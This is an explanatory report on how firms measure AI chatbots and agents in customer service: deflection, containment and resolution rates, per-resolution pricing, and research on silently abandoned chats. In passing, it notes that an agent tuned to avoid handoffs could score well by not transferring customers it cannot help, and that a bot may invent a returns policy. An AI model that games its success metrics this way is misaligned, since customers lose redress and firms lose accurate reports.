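# Complaint deflection by automated customer service, and what it shows about systems that quiet grievances

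## Contacts, claims and redress in customer service

Customer service is the part of an organisation that deals with its customers and with others who depend on it, such as taxpayers dealing with a tax office. Its staff answer questions, correct records, take complaints and pay refunds. Each approach by a customer, whether by phone, chat, email or web form, is called a contact. Contacts cost money, so organisations have long put recorded menus and help pages between customers and staff, and they now add AI systems that can hold a conversation and change a customer's account. When such a system keeps a contact from reaching an employee, the industry calls it deflection. The deflection rate is the share of contacts that never reach an employee, and it includes both customers who got what they needed and customers who gave up.

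### One contact, from the phone menu to the court

Suppose a customer orders a kettle and receives a toaster. She rings the shop, and a recorded menu sorts her call by the key she presses or the phrase she speaks. It may also try to move her off the phone. *Call deflection* (2025), a white paper from Cisco, which sells this kind of system, describes a menu that offers to switch mobile callers to text message or WhatsApp, where a chatbot or an employee takes over. If she had started on the shop's website, she might have been connected to the chatbot straight away.

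Older chatbots mostly matched a message to a stock answer. A current AI agent is a program built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. It reads the customer's message, follows the shop's written policy and uses "tools", commands that look something up in the shop's records or change them. A standard test called tau-bench gives a fair picture of the job. As *CAST* (2026) describes it, the retail part of the test is a fictional shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which alter records, and faces 115 tasks such as cancellations, returns, exchanges and changes of address. Another language model plays the customer. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) stresses that the agent takes consequential actions as well as talking, and notes that small ambiguities in the policy can change whether a run counts as a success.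 Real shops' policies are presumably at least as ambiguous.

A current agent can handle the kettle case alone. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, reports on the new version of the contact-centre software sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced on 30 November 2026. The agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item was sent, produces a return address and issues the refund. It brings in a person only if the refund exceeds a limit set by the firm or the case needs human judgment. It is harder to say how common this is in practice. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) advertised refunds without human intervention a year earlier, but Wheatley writes that agents still needed help from staff with returns until the new release. Each client chooses its own refund limit, so the software may be capable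 of more than a client allows.

If the AI agent cannot settle the matter or is not allowed to, it escalates by passing the contact to a human agent. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, model whoever handles the contact first as a gatekeeper to a more expensive expert. The gatekeeper works down an ordered list of possible solutions, each with its own duration and chance of success. After a failure, it can try the next solution or transfer the customer. In a "warm" transfer, the gatekeeper stays to explain the case to the expert. In a "cold" one, the customer has to start again in the next channel. Customers the researchers surveyed preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait. Chatbots have typically managed only cold ones, though the new AWS agent is supposed to keep the context and stay with the customer to the end.

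Human agents also work under limits, but a supervisor can make exceptions. The firm, which would have to pay, makes every decision unless the customer goes to an ombudsman (an independent office that rules on complaints against firms or public bodies) or to a court. Few complaints about something like a kettle get that far. But customers do care about being able to get from the machine to a person. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research company Gartner (2026), 87% called it essential that a firm using generative AI offer a way to reach a human. From January 2027, California businesses must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

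### How much of this firms use in 2026

Spending on AI is well ahead of its results. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 heads of customer service in April and May and found that their AI spending had grown by 38% and their total budgets by 2%. Leaders were increasingly moving money from labour and overheads to pay for AI. Some firms now send every caller to AI first. PYMNTS's *CarMax Lets AI Take the Call, Not the Sale* (2026) reports that CarMax, an American used-car chain, has an AI voice agent answer every inbound customer call, mainly in the hope of booking appraisals, visits and test drives.

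Customers have been slower to adopt automated service. In another part of its customer survey, Gartner (2026) found that use of companies' own chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022, and that people with a service problem were about three times likelier to turn to an outside AI tool. CarMax callers cannot choose whether their calls are automated, so flat chatbot use in early 2026 is compatible with a good deal of automation since then. Only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their AI projects.

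Human agents also remain. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service leaders and found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 85% were widening the duties of the staff they had. Leaders still rated phone and live chat as their most valuable channels. There is usually still a person behind the software, and it matters a lot which customers get through to one.

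### What a contact costs

Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) put the median cost of a contact at $13.50 when a person handles it and $1.84 in self-service. An older comparison by Gartner (2019) had $8.01 against about ten cents. (The 2019 figures are averages, so the two pairs make a poor trend line, but the gap is wide in both.)

A gap of that size makes an automated first stage worth having even if it mostly fails. Write *h* for the cost of a human contact, *a* for the cost of an automated one, and *p* for the share of contacts that go no further than the automated stage. Sending everybody to the machine first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*h* per contact on average, and sending everybody straight to a person costs *h*. The machine-first arrangement is cheaper when

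$$p > \frac{a}{h} = \frac{1.84}{13.50} \approx 0.14$$

or about one contact in seven. As it happens, Fisher (2024), in *Only 1 in 7 Customer Service Queries Resolved with Self-Service*, reports a survey of 5,728 customers who said that self-service had fully resolved 14% of their issues, and just 36% of the ones they called very simple. The match is partly luck. Some of those customers never tried self-service, so the success rate among people who did try must be higher. What matters more is what *p* counts. It is the share of contacts that never reach a person, and nothing in the formula requires that the machine solved anything. A customer who hangs up in disgust saves the firm $13.50 just as surely as one who got her answer.

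These costs are changing. In November 2022 Dada and colleagues interviewed a contractor that runs help desks for universities. Its clients paid a fixed sum to develop a chatbot, plus a little for maintenance, and could then put almost any number of enquiries through it. An agent built on a large language model adds a computing cost with every exchange. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved problem, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. If that is right, a firm with a cheap call centre abroad may lose much of its reason to automate, though a firm paying $13.50 will not.

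### Failure demand

A good way to get fewer contacts is to stop causing them. John Seddon, a British management writer, noticed that many people rang call centres because the organisation had failed to do something or had done it wrong. He called these contacts failure demand, as opposed to the "true" demand of people with new business. The Open University's *Is some demand unnecessary?*, a piece of course material, says that unhappy customers reporting a problem can make up as much as 80% of the calls to a service centre. The kettle call is failure demand. If the shop fixes the labels in its warehouse, the customer gets her kettle and has nothing to complain about, so the drop in complaints is real.

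Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), estimated that failure demand made up 72% of its calls in 2023-24, up from 65% in 2018-19, according to *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC's definition is looser than Seddon's because it includes customers' own errors and people chasing progress before HMRC has missed a deadline, so 72% overstates the share of calls that HMRC caused. Still, the auditors concluded that HMRC causes many of the avoidable calls. They also reported that advisers had not fully followed procedure in 34% of the phone and postal cases HMRC sampled, which may lead some of those customers to contact HMRC again.

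HMRC also estimated that callers could have dealt with 66% of calls online. The two estimates must overlap heavily, so many calls could be prevented in either of two ways. For example, HMRC could prevent a call about a late repayment by letting the person check its progress online or by paying on time. HMRC's long-standing strategy was to move people online, and it had set no target for reducing failure demand.

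### When firm and customer want different things

People who run computer help desks use the term "service request" for a user's formal request for something, and the glossary of Octopus ITSM, a help-desk software product, gives resetting a password as an example. Here the term means any contact where the solution costs the firm little and suits both sides, as a password reset does. The customer wants to get back into her account, and the firm wants her back in because she can't buy anything until she logs in. Neither wants a phone call about it. If the chatbot sends a link and she doesn't contact the firm again, the link probably worked, because someone still locked out has every reason to return.

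A claim is a contact that asks for something the firm would have to give up, such as a refund or compensation. Suppose the right kettle arrives this time, but cracked. The customer wants her $60 back, and the shop suspects that she dropped it. At the median costs above, refunding her through an automated agent costs the shop $61.84, while having a human agent hear and refuse her claim costs $13.50. If she argues with the chatbot and gives up, the shop spends only $1.84. On this contact alone, the shop therefore spends least when she gives up with nothing. It might still pay to keep her as a customer or protect its reputation. It might also be right about the kettle, since a claim can be false or mistaken. But the customer and the shop no longer want the same thing, and her silence afterwards is much weaker evidence that anyone solved her problem.

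The line between the two kinds of contact depends partly on the amount claimed. A $10 refund costs less than having a human agent discuss whether to pay it, so a sensible firm pays without arguing and handles the claim much like a password reset. The refund limits in the AWS software let a firm choose the amount below which it does this.

Dada and colleagues' model illustrates the limits of considering only service requests. In the model, adding a chatbot can improve service quality because it may become optimal for the human agents to handle their own cases better. But the basic version assumes that the firm earns revenue each time it resolves a customer's issue, and that no customer it has begun to serve leaves before then. These assumptions are reasonable for a university help desk. In a refund dispute, however, the firm loses money by resolving the issue in the customer's favour, and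 customers do leave, so there is no particular reason to expect the result to carry over.

Claims also have a history before they reach the firm. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a much-used framework in the sociology of law, divides the path from harm to dispute into steps. A person notices that something has harmed her ("naming"). She has a grievance once she holds somebody else responsible and thinks something could be done about it ("blaming"). She then asks the party responsible for a remedy ("claiming"). If that party rejects the claim, even in part, there is a dispute, and a delay that she takes for resistance counts as a rejection. Redress would mean putting the wrong right with a sound kettle or compensating her with the $60. According to Felstiner and colleagues, only a small fraction of harmful experiences become disputes, and most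 of the rest drop out early. Some people never notice the harm or never blame anyone for it, and others have a grievance but tell only those close to them. A firm's records begin with the claim, so they cannot show how many grievances there were. Miller and Sarat had to survey households to estimate that number in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*.

Firms seldom run such surveys, and manage by what their own systems count. These counts are proxy measures, which people track because they usually move with the thing they care about. A fall in calls to staff probably does mean fewer unsolved problems, as long as nobody's bonus depends on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. A target gives people a reason to look for the easiest way to move the number. Repairing the warehouse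 reduces calls, but so does taking the phone number off the website, which is much easier. Wheatley reports that new AWS tools help firms find AI agents that hand too many contacts to humans. These tools are useful for spotting broken automation, but they carry the same risk, since an agent tuned to avoid handoffs could score well by failing to transfer customers it cannot help.

HMRC turned away nearly a third of its calls in the first eleven months of 2023-24. At first a recorded message only told callers about the online services, but later HMRC began to end some calls after the message had played. The National Audit Office found that satisfaction was low among people who heard the message, and that HMRC did not know how many of them solved their problem online. Some presumably found what they needed in a few minutes, while others may still have the wrong tax code. The call figures do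 not distinguish between these outcomes, and a fall in complaints likewise does not show whether the grievances were resolved.

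## What deflection, containment and resolution rates count

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop's chatbot in a week. Three hundred escalate to a human agent, and the other 700 conversations end with the bot. In 400 of those, the bot solves the problem. In 120 it fails and the customer comes back later, and in 180 it fails and the customer never comes back. The shop's software records the escalations and may recognise the customers who return. It can't directly tell the 400 whose problems were solved from the 180 who gave up, because both groups just stopped typing. Most disagreement over how to measure a chatbot is about those 180 customers.

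### Deflection and containment

The deflection rate is

$$\frac{\text{contacts that never reach a human agent}}{\text{all contacts}} = \frac{700}{1000} = 70\%$$

Zendesk, a large maker of customer service software, counts any conversation that does not end in escalation as deflected, even one that ends with the "default reply", the stock message a bot sends when it fails to interpret a question. The deflection rate therefore rises when a customer rephrases her question three times, gets the same apology each time and leaves.

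The containment rate leaves out anyone who went straight to a person:

$$\frac{\text{conversations that begin and end with the automated system}}{\text{conversations that begin with it}}$$

Containment in the example is also 70%. If another 1,000 customers had phoned the staff directly, containment would still be 70%, but deflection would fall to 35%. Decagon's *Deflection rate*, a glossary entry from a company that sells AI agents, points out that a chatbot can have high containment just because the firm sends it only simple contacts.

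Both rates count the 300 unsolved bot conversations as successes. They also count every escalation as a failure, even when the bot correctly passes a fraud report straight to a person. Salesforce now keeps a separate count of customers on its help site who immediately ask for a person, so that they aren't counted as the bot's failures.

Firms don't agree on the formula. *What Is Ticket Deflection?* by Voiceflow, another seller of AI agents, collects four versions. Zendesk's divides the number of people who use the help centre by the number who file tickets, so a firm where four customers help themselves for every one who files a ticket has a deflection rate of 4. Decagon's formula gives 80% for the same customers. Another version counts help-centre sessions, and the strictest counts a contact as deflected only if the customer does not return about the same issue within 24 to 72 hours.

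Sometimes the formula does not match its stated purpose. According to Front's *Deflection rate (%)*, a help page from another software maker, the metric tracks how often a chatbot "fully resolves a chat visitor's inquiry". The formula divides the number of conversations "successfully ended & archived by your chatbot" by the number that reach the end of a scripted path. A conversation counts as archived if the visitor reaches the end of a path and the firm has switched on "Archive and end chat" for that step, whether or not the answer helped. Visitors who leave halfway are not counted at all.

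Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training unit, first defines the deflection rate as the share of sessions that end without escalation. When it later explains a chart, it counts only sessions that end at the user's request as "deflected" and those that time out as "abandoned". Its example is a fictional resort with 38% deflection, 42% escalation and 27% abandonment. The first definition would put deflection at 58%, and the three rates add up to 107%, so they can't be separate outcomes.

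The resort's manager uses the figures well. He sees that abandonment is rising, traces it to the part of the bot that books scuba and snorkelling trips, and fixes an ambiguous instruction. He has good reason to look, because the resort loses a sale when a customer abandons a booking. A firm has less reason to investigate abandoned refund requests, which save it money.

A real improvement in service can lower the deflection rate, as Decagon notes. Suppose the shop corrects the labels in its warehouse, which prevents 200 of the easy contacts that the bot used to solve. Now 500 of 800 contacts end with the bot, and the deflection rate falls from 70% to 62.5%.

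### Confirmed and assumed resolution

A resolution rate is supposed to count solved problems. Intercom, the company behind an AI agent called Fin, splits resolutions into two kinds. As Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, explains, Intercom records a confirmed resolution when the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory. It records an assumed resolution when she "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". For Fin, 24 hours of silence after an answer is enough. More generally, a confirmed resolution can also rest on a record that the firm delivered the remedy. The two formulas are

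$$\text{confirmed resolution rate} = \frac{\text{contacts with a customer's yes or a recorded remedy}}{\text{all contacts}}$$

$$\text{assumed resolution rate} = \frac{\text{contacts that end with the bot and no further request}}{\text{all contacts}}$$

The bot in the example actually solved 40% of cases, but the shop's assumed resolution rate is higher. If the shop recognises all 120 returning customers and removes them from the resolved count, the rate is 580 out of 1,000, or 58%. If they return by phone and nobody connects the calls to the chats, it is 70%, the same as the deflection rate. Vendors often divide by the bot's conversations alone, which makes no difference in this example.

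Intercom explicitly distinguishes resolutions that customers confirm from those it assumes. Microsoft's tool for building agents asks the customer "Did that answer your question?" and counts the session as resolved if she says yes or doesn't answer. Salesforce's help site defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handoff, and Salesforce counts customer-confirmed resolutions separately. Its abandonment category covers only people who leave before asking anything. Workato's *AgentX Support* describes its "self service rate" as conversations resolved without a handover, but calculates it as conversations without a handover.

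Counting resolutions by customer confirmation also produces errors. It misses satisfied customers who close the chat without replying, and there must be many of them. It also includes some dissatisfied customers, because Intercom accepts "Ok thanks" as confirmation, and polite people type that when they give up. A customer can also sincerely confirm a wrong answer. DigitalGenius' *The risks of relying on Deflection rate alone* (2026) calls this a "false-positive deflection", as when the bot invents a returns policy, the customer believes it, and the dashboard shows a success.

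A record of the remedy is better evidence of resolution than a customer's thanks or silence. Robinson (2026), in *Why Customers Abandon Contact Center Self-Service (and How to Prevent It)*, recommends counting completed tasks, such as a password reset that worked, instead of visits to a help article. Completion is easy to count when the bot makes the change itself, but harder when the customer wanted advice or the firm refused the request.

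Some vendors now have a language model read the conversation and judge whether the bot solved the problem. Ada, which sells AI agents, describes its method in *What is automated resolution?* (2026). A model reviews a sample of closed conversations, and each passes only if the bot's replies were relevant, accurate and safe. Across more than 350 deployments, Ada reports average containment of about 72% and automated resolution of about 52% on the same conversations. These are Ada's figures for its own product, but a vendor has no obvious reason to invent a 20-point gap.

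Ada gives its method of judging conversations an error margin of 0.06%. In an earlier OpenAI customer story, *Ada uses GPT‑4 to deliver a new customer service standard*, Ada's product chief Mike Gozzo said that the system agreed with a human reader 80–90% of the time. The two numbers presumably measure different things, since a large sample can give a precise average even when some of the labels are wrong. Agreement with a reader matters more here, but even a perfect reader sees only the transcript, which can show that the bot promised a refund but not whether the money arrived. Ada's criteria also fit service requests better than claims. A polite and accurate explanation of why the customer gets no refund would seem to meet all three, which is reasonable if the refund policy is fair.

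Vendors also change their definitions. Until May 2026, Zendesk's "automated resolution rate" counted only "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) adds "contained" resolutions, where the AI agent handled a meaningful request with no human involvement or follow-up afterwards. In the example, if the judge made no errors and everybody got a proper reply, the rate would have risen from 40% to 58% with no change in the service. Zendesk warned clients that their rates might rise, and it recalculated up to two years of past data, so the jump would not show on a chart. It also displays the two kinds separately, so a manager can still find the stricter number. Ada began gradually changing its grading on 10 November 2026 and told clients that their rates might move even though the bot stayed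 the same.

### Repeat contacts and satisfaction scores

The repeat-contact rate is meant to catch problems that the bot closed without solving:

$$\frac{\text{contacts closed by the bot that the customer follows up within a set time}}{\text{contacts closed by the bot}} = \frac{120}{700} \approx 17\%$$

Voiceflow uses a window of 24 to 48 hours and calls this rate the clearest single sign of an inflated deflection figure. The rate is easy to collect, and it counts the 120. It also wrongly includes anyone who returns with a new question, unless the firm matches the subject as well as the person. It misses a customer who waits a week for a refund that never comes, often misses one who switches from chat to phone, and cannot include the 180.

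The satisfaction score, or CSAT, comes from a short survey after the conversation:

$$\frac{\text{satisfied answers}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Some firms, including Microsoft, instead average the ratings of customers who take a survey, which can mislead if satisfied customers are more likely to respond. Suppose that a quarter of the 400 customers with solved problems respond and are satisfied, while one in twenty of the 300 others respond and are dissatisfied. The bot then gets 100 good ratings and 15 bad ones, a satisfaction score of 87%, although it solved only 57% of the conversations that ended with it. Customers may also rate the result rather than the service, so someone whose false claim the bot rightly refused may give it one star.

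### Hiding the button

Now the shop hides the button for reaching a human, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have escalated quit for good. The example assumes that human agents solve 80% of the cases that reach them, and it leaves out what happens to the 120 who return.

| Measure | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection rate | 70% | 80% |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
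| Assumed resolution rate, returns removed | 58% | 68% |
| Repeat-contact rate | 17% | 15% |
| Satisfaction score, with the reply rates above | 87% | 83% |
| Share the bot really solved | 40% | 40% |
| Problems solved by bot or staff | 640 | 560 |

Deflection, containment and assumed resolution each rise by ten points, even though the bot is no better than before and 80 fewer customers have a solution. The repeat-contact rate also improves, because the customers who quit are counted in the denominator but not the numerator. Only the satisfaction score gets worse, and its four-point fall could easily be attributed to a bad week. If the customers who quit never see the survey, the score does not change at all.

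Voiceflow also recommends tracking the cost per resolution across bot and staff. At Gartner's median costs of $1.84 for an automated contact and $13.50 for a human one, the shop spent $5,890 to solve 640 problems, or $9.20 each. After hiding the button, it spends $4,540 to solve 560, or $8.11 each. Problems that need a person cost more to solve, so turning some of them away lowers the average. To notice the damage, the shop would have to divide solved problems by everyone who asked for help, which would require finding out what happened to the people who left.

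This example is made up, and a shop that hid its button might lose customers or collect angry reviews. But managers do know how to push containment up. Ada quotes Lukáš Maršálek, who runs digital support at the travel company eSky, as saying he could produce 100% containment "tomorrow" by making the customer's experience worse.

### Paying per resolution

Some vendors charge by the resolution, so how they define a resolution also determines the bill. Intercom charges $0.99 for each one. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation AI Pricing* gives Zendesk's price as $1.50 if the client commits to a volume and $2.00 for each one beyond that. The argument for this pricing is that the client pays nothing when the bot fails, so the seller has a reason to build a better bot. Salesforce charges $2.00 per conversation, whether or not the bot succeeds.

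Intercom charges for a resolution when Fin gives an answer and the customer doesn't reply. According to Sher's article, this includes customers who leave frustrated with the answer. Intercom does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and escalates, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even months later. If she phones instead, the charge apparently stands. Some clients set Fin to collect information before a handover. If a customer asks for a person and then goes quiet when Fin asks for details, Intercom counts this as a resolution and charges for it, according to Sher's article, although the article states elsewhere that there is no charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human.

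Intercom charges $0.99 if Fin guesses at an answer and the customer leaves, but nothing if she leaves after a clarifying question, because Fin has not given an answer. This gives Intercom a financial incentive to have Fin guess, though it may not act on it. By default, Fin escalates frustrated customers, which gives up revenue, and Intercom advises clients to set further rules for escalation.

In the example, a seller on these terms bills the shop $574.20 for 580 resolutions, including $178.20 for the 180 customers who left with nothing. Once the shop hides the button, the bill goes up by $99, provided the 100 customers who quit do so after an answer and without typing a request for a person. The shop has little reason to object, because it also avoids 100 human contacts at $13.50 each, a saving of $1,350. The shop and the seller both gain, and the customers who lose are not parties to the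 contract. If the contacts were claims, the shop would also save the refunds.

Fin's pricing guide states that only issues "confirmed solved" count as resolutions, but Intercom's own billing rules also count conversations where the person simply left. The guide advertises an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 7,000 clients, and offers some clients up to $1 million if Fin's rate does not exceed 65%. If those figures follow the billing rules, they include these conversations too.

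Zendesk's criterion is stricter. In 2024 it counted a conversation as an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity, provided an AI check found the bot's reply relevant. It now bills only for verified resolutions, so it should not charge for the 180 if its model classifies them as failures. Zendesk's own model therefore determines when Zendesk gets paid, though clients can read the conversations and disagree.

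### What customers report

A survey can reach customers who stopped responding to the software, whose silence doesn't show whether their issue was resolved. Gartner (2024) found in a December 2023 customer survey that 14% of issues were fully resolved in self-service, which includes websites and help pages as well as chatbots. Since 73% of those customers used self-service at some point, the success rate among people who tried it was roughly 14/73, or 19%. The most common reason for failure, in 43% of cases, was that customers couldn't find anything relevant to their issue.

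Firms report much better results. Rendelman and McIntosh (2024), in *What Successful Organizations Get Right About Self-Service*, found that customer service leaders put their average self-service resolution rate at 41%. The leaders' firms did not necessarily serve these customers, and the leaders probably left out people who never tried self-service, so 19% is a fairer comparison than 14%. The firms' figure is still about twice as high, as one would expect if many firms count a customer's silence as a resolution.

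Resolution rates vary widely by type of problem. In a small survey by Gartner (2023), 58% of chatbot users making a return or cancellation resolved it, compared with 17% of those with a billing dispute. Some may have needed a human agent's help, so the bots' own success rates could be lower. A routine return usually follows a published policy, much like a service request, whereas in a billing dispute the customer claims that a charge is wrong.

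The 14% figure is from 2023, up from 9% in 2019, when Gartner used somewhat different wording. It is probably higher today because AI agents have improved so much since 2023. The newer figure of 50% in Hospitality Net's *Ten AI Customer Service Statistics for 2026* is the share of American customers who have ever resolved an issue without a human, so it includes someone who succeeded once in ten attempts. In Gartner's survey from February and March (Gartner, 2026), 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, 7% had used one in their latest service interaction, and only 27% would try one again after a bad experience.

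### The case for deflection

The argument for deflection is that the bot solved 400 customers' problems. If the shop has enough staff for only 300 contacts a week, they solve 240 problems without the bot and leave 700 customers waiting. With the bot, the total rises to 640, and staff time goes to people who asked for a person. Having staff answer everyone would solve 800 problems, but it would cost $13,500 instead of $5,890. Few firms will pay that, and those that do will recover it in their prices.

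An instant answer is better than a good answer after forty minutes on hold, at least for a simple question. Microsoft makes this argument and adds that staff can then concentrate on complex work. In Gartner's 2026 survey, half of customers agreed that generative AI makes dealing with a company easier. A machine is also better than a person at some jobs. Ada describes a case at Dott, which rents out scooters and bikes, where a rider cannot end a trip because the GPS has failed. The AI agent works out what has happened and closes the ride directly in Dott's system. Dott's operations chief says no human can do this instantly.

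Staff freed from routine contacts can take hard cases, though a firm can also lay them off. IPSY, a beauty subscription company and another Ada client, puts the savings back into customer care. Decagon expects staff who get fewer routine contacts to be more satisfied and less likely to quit, but also to need more training and more time per case.

Deflection is also practical to measure, because counting escalations requires no survey and no model to judge conversations. Once a firm has fixed its formula, there is little to dispute about the result. For service requests, the deflection rate is also a decent proxy. DigitalGenius and Robinson both criticise it as a headline number but would keep it on the dashboard.

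All of this supports having the bot, but not hiding the button for reaching a human agent, which adds nothing to the 400. A shop can keep that button visible and still get nearly every benefit the bot's defenders describe. In 2026, Gartner similarly advised using chatbots for issues they reliably resolve and making them connectors to human support instead of "containment traps". The defence of the bot is weakest where a manager has a deflection target and the contacts are claims.

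### Who rejects the measure, and what they sell

Kane Simms, a chatbot consultant, was criticizing containment by 2021. In a blog post that Ada quotes, he wrote that it shows nothing about whether customers got what they needed, and that the word makes them sound like a virus. Much of the industry has since come to agree. Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, called resolution "the only metric that matters in customer service" while launching a product that Zendesk sells by the resolution, according to The Letter Two's *Zendesk’s New AI Resolution Platform Aims to Tackle Customer Service’s Biggest Question* (2025).

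Nearly all the critics sell something like this. Voiceflow offers software that scores every transcript, and DigitalGenius sells AI support that it advertises as accurate. Ada told OpenAI that many products, including its own, could easily reach 80–100% containment. A company that thinks its bot is better can't show that with a measure on which everyone scores well. Ada also disclosed that its previous product had contained 70% of conversations and resolved 30%. This was unusually frank, but Ada was also reporting that the replacement resolved up to 60%.

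Vendors that charge per conversation have the opposite interest and criticize resolution pricing. Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, writes for Decagon that an upset user can leave and be counted as a resolution, and that a seller paid per conversation has no incentive to push partial resolutions. Both points are right. In the example, a seller charging $0.80 per conversation gets $800 whether or not the shop hides its button. It also gets $800 if its bot solves nothing, at least until the client leaves. Clients often judge a bot by its deflection rate, and Jiang promises them "higher deflection rates" in the same article.

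Independent analysts are more favourable to paying by result. Forrester wrote in 2026 that Zendesk's charge for verified resolutions aligns its commercial model with business outcomes. Info-Tech Research Group was more careful, and considered the claim of verified resolution unverifiable without a tool that scores every conversation, as Zendesk's Quality Score does. Most contact centres review only a small share of their conversations. Scoring them all would make it much harder to pass off a useless answer as a solution, though the score would still be based on what the customer typed before leaving.

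## Customers who give up without saying so

The 180 customers who left the shop's chatbot with nothing were made up. Real customers like them are hard to count because people who give up on a chat rarely say so. Leaving a conversation unserved, without closing it or telling the system, is called silent abandonment. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it from the records of 17 companies in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*.

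### What an unanswered message can mean

Suppose a customer opens a chat with her phone company, types that her bill is $40 too high, and waits for an employee. If she closes the window, the software records the time and counts her as having abandoned the queue. If she leaves with the window open, the software doesn't detect this, and an employee eventually writes to someone who isn't there. She may instead read the employee's explanation, accept it and leave without saying thanks. Or she may lose patience and pursue the complaint by phone, in which case the employee in the chat may work on a problem that a colleague has already fixed.

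Customers who give up leave a distinctive trace only if they close the chat window. Otherwise, the record shows a customer's message followed by an employee's unanswered replies. Castellanos and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, every company counts these chats as served. This is the same practice as assumed resolution, applied to chats with human staff.

The data came from LivePerson, which makes chat software. The smallest of the 17 companies handled about 23,000 conversations a month and the largest more than 740,000. Customers who closed the window while waiting accounted for 0.1% to 10.1% of conversations. Customers who wrote while waiting and then never replied to the employee accounted for 3% to 70%, with an average of 22%. The paper's abstract gives 3% to 70% as the share who abandon silently, but these figures are upper limits because they also include people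 who got an answer and didn't acknowledge it.

### Telling the served from the departed

To get a figure below the upper limit, the researchers needed the text of the conversations, which they obtained from one of the companies, an American telecoms firm, for May 2017. Of the firm's 332,978 conversations that month, 24.4% were ambiguous. The researchers labelled a random 650 of these by hand. The customer had left before the employee arrived in 308 of them and had received service in the other 342.

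They then trained a support vector machine on most of the labelled chats. This is a standard method that looks for the boundary that best separates two sets of examples. The classifier used how long the customer had waited, how long the employee had worked on the chat, and how often certain words appeared, drawn from the 50 customer words and 50 employee words most closely associated with leaving.

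The classifier gives each chat a probability of silent abandonment, and the researchers counted anything above 0.47 as a case. On test data, this caught 85% of the customers who had left and correctly identified 76% of those who had stayed. On another 100 chats, it was right 91% of the time. It classified 51.8% of the ambiguous chats as silent abandonment, which amounts to 12.6% of the firm's conversations. The firm knew only about the 5.1% who had closed the window. Its real abandonment rate was closer to 17.7%, and 71.3% of the people who abandoned did so silently.

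These figures are probably a little high. A classifier that wrongly flags 24% of the customers who stayed will overcount the ones who left. If *s* is the true share of silent abandonment among the ambiguous chats, the share flagged should be

$$0.85s + 0.24(1 - s) = 0.518$$

which gives *s* ≈ 0.46. The hand-labelled sample gives almost the same answer, since 308 out of 650 is 47%. Silent abandonment would then be between 11% and 12% of all conversations, still at least twice what the firm could see.

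Some companies don't let customers type until an employee joins the chat. A customer there who never types anything has almost certainly left, so no classifier is needed. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023), an earlier version of the research, counted these departures directly. Silent abandonment at these companies ranged from 3% to 59% of conversations and made up about two-thirds of all abandonment on average. At one transport company it was only 5.2% of conversations, and most people who gave up closed the window. Silent abandonment is therefore not peculiar to the telecoms firm, but the rate varies too much to apply that firm's 12.6% to other companies.

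Firms have good reasons to let customers type while they wait, even though this design makes departures the hardest to detect. At the telecoms firm, customers who did so were willing to wait 2.83 times as long, and their chats took 13.2% less of the employee's time.

### Who pays for an empty chat

Employees at the telecoms firm spent an average of 20 minutes on each customer who had left. They spent most of that time waiting, because company policy required at least two follow-up messages ten minutes apart. The chat then stayed open for another 114 minutes on average, mainly because the software closed idle chats only after two hours. Castellanos and colleagues calculate that departed customers took up 15.3% of the staff's chat capacity. They multiply this by a typical American salary of $35,664 to get a loss of $5,457 per employee per year.

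That figure seems too high as a measure of wasted work. These employees handled about four chats at once, so they could answer the other customers while one chat was idle, and only 3.2% of their messages went to people who had already left. But an abandoned chat still takes up a slot, which keeps another customer waiting, and people tend to leave when waits are long.

One proposed remedy is to move customers suspected of having left further back in the queue. The researchers concede that this may seem unfair to a customer who is still there. It could also make the prediction come true, since a longer wait gives her another reason to leave.

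All the agents at the telecoms firm were human, and its customers left while queuing for them. A bot answers at once, so people are more likely to leave after a useless reply than before any reply. The 12.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how many customers give up on bots. Records of bot chats and phone menu calls do have the same ambiguity, though. Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate by Carmeli and colleagues, based on call lengths, that 17% of callers abandoned one automated phone system.

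Firms have a motive to find customers who silently leave a human agent, because those customers waste paid time, and that loss can be measured in dollars. The same motive doesn't apply to bots, since a customer who silently gives up on one can save the firm money, as with the cracked kettle.

### Deciding when a chat is over

A firm could recover much of the lost capacity by closing quiet chats sooner, but it would cut off customers who type slowly or are looking for an order number. In a January 2026 working paper, *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov studied this risk in 70,662 chats from late 2021 between an American food delivery company's customers and its staff.

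The researchers counted a chat as successfully closed if the customer ended it by giving thanks or saying she needed nothing more, and didn't return within an hour to complain of being cut off. Only 5,145 chats, about 7%, met this test. The researchers also searched for customers who did return with that complaint, and matched 96 of them by hand to their earlier chats. For the remaining 65,421 chats, or 93%, these signals didn't show whether the company had solved the problem. A dashboard that treats chats as resolved by default would count many of them as successes.

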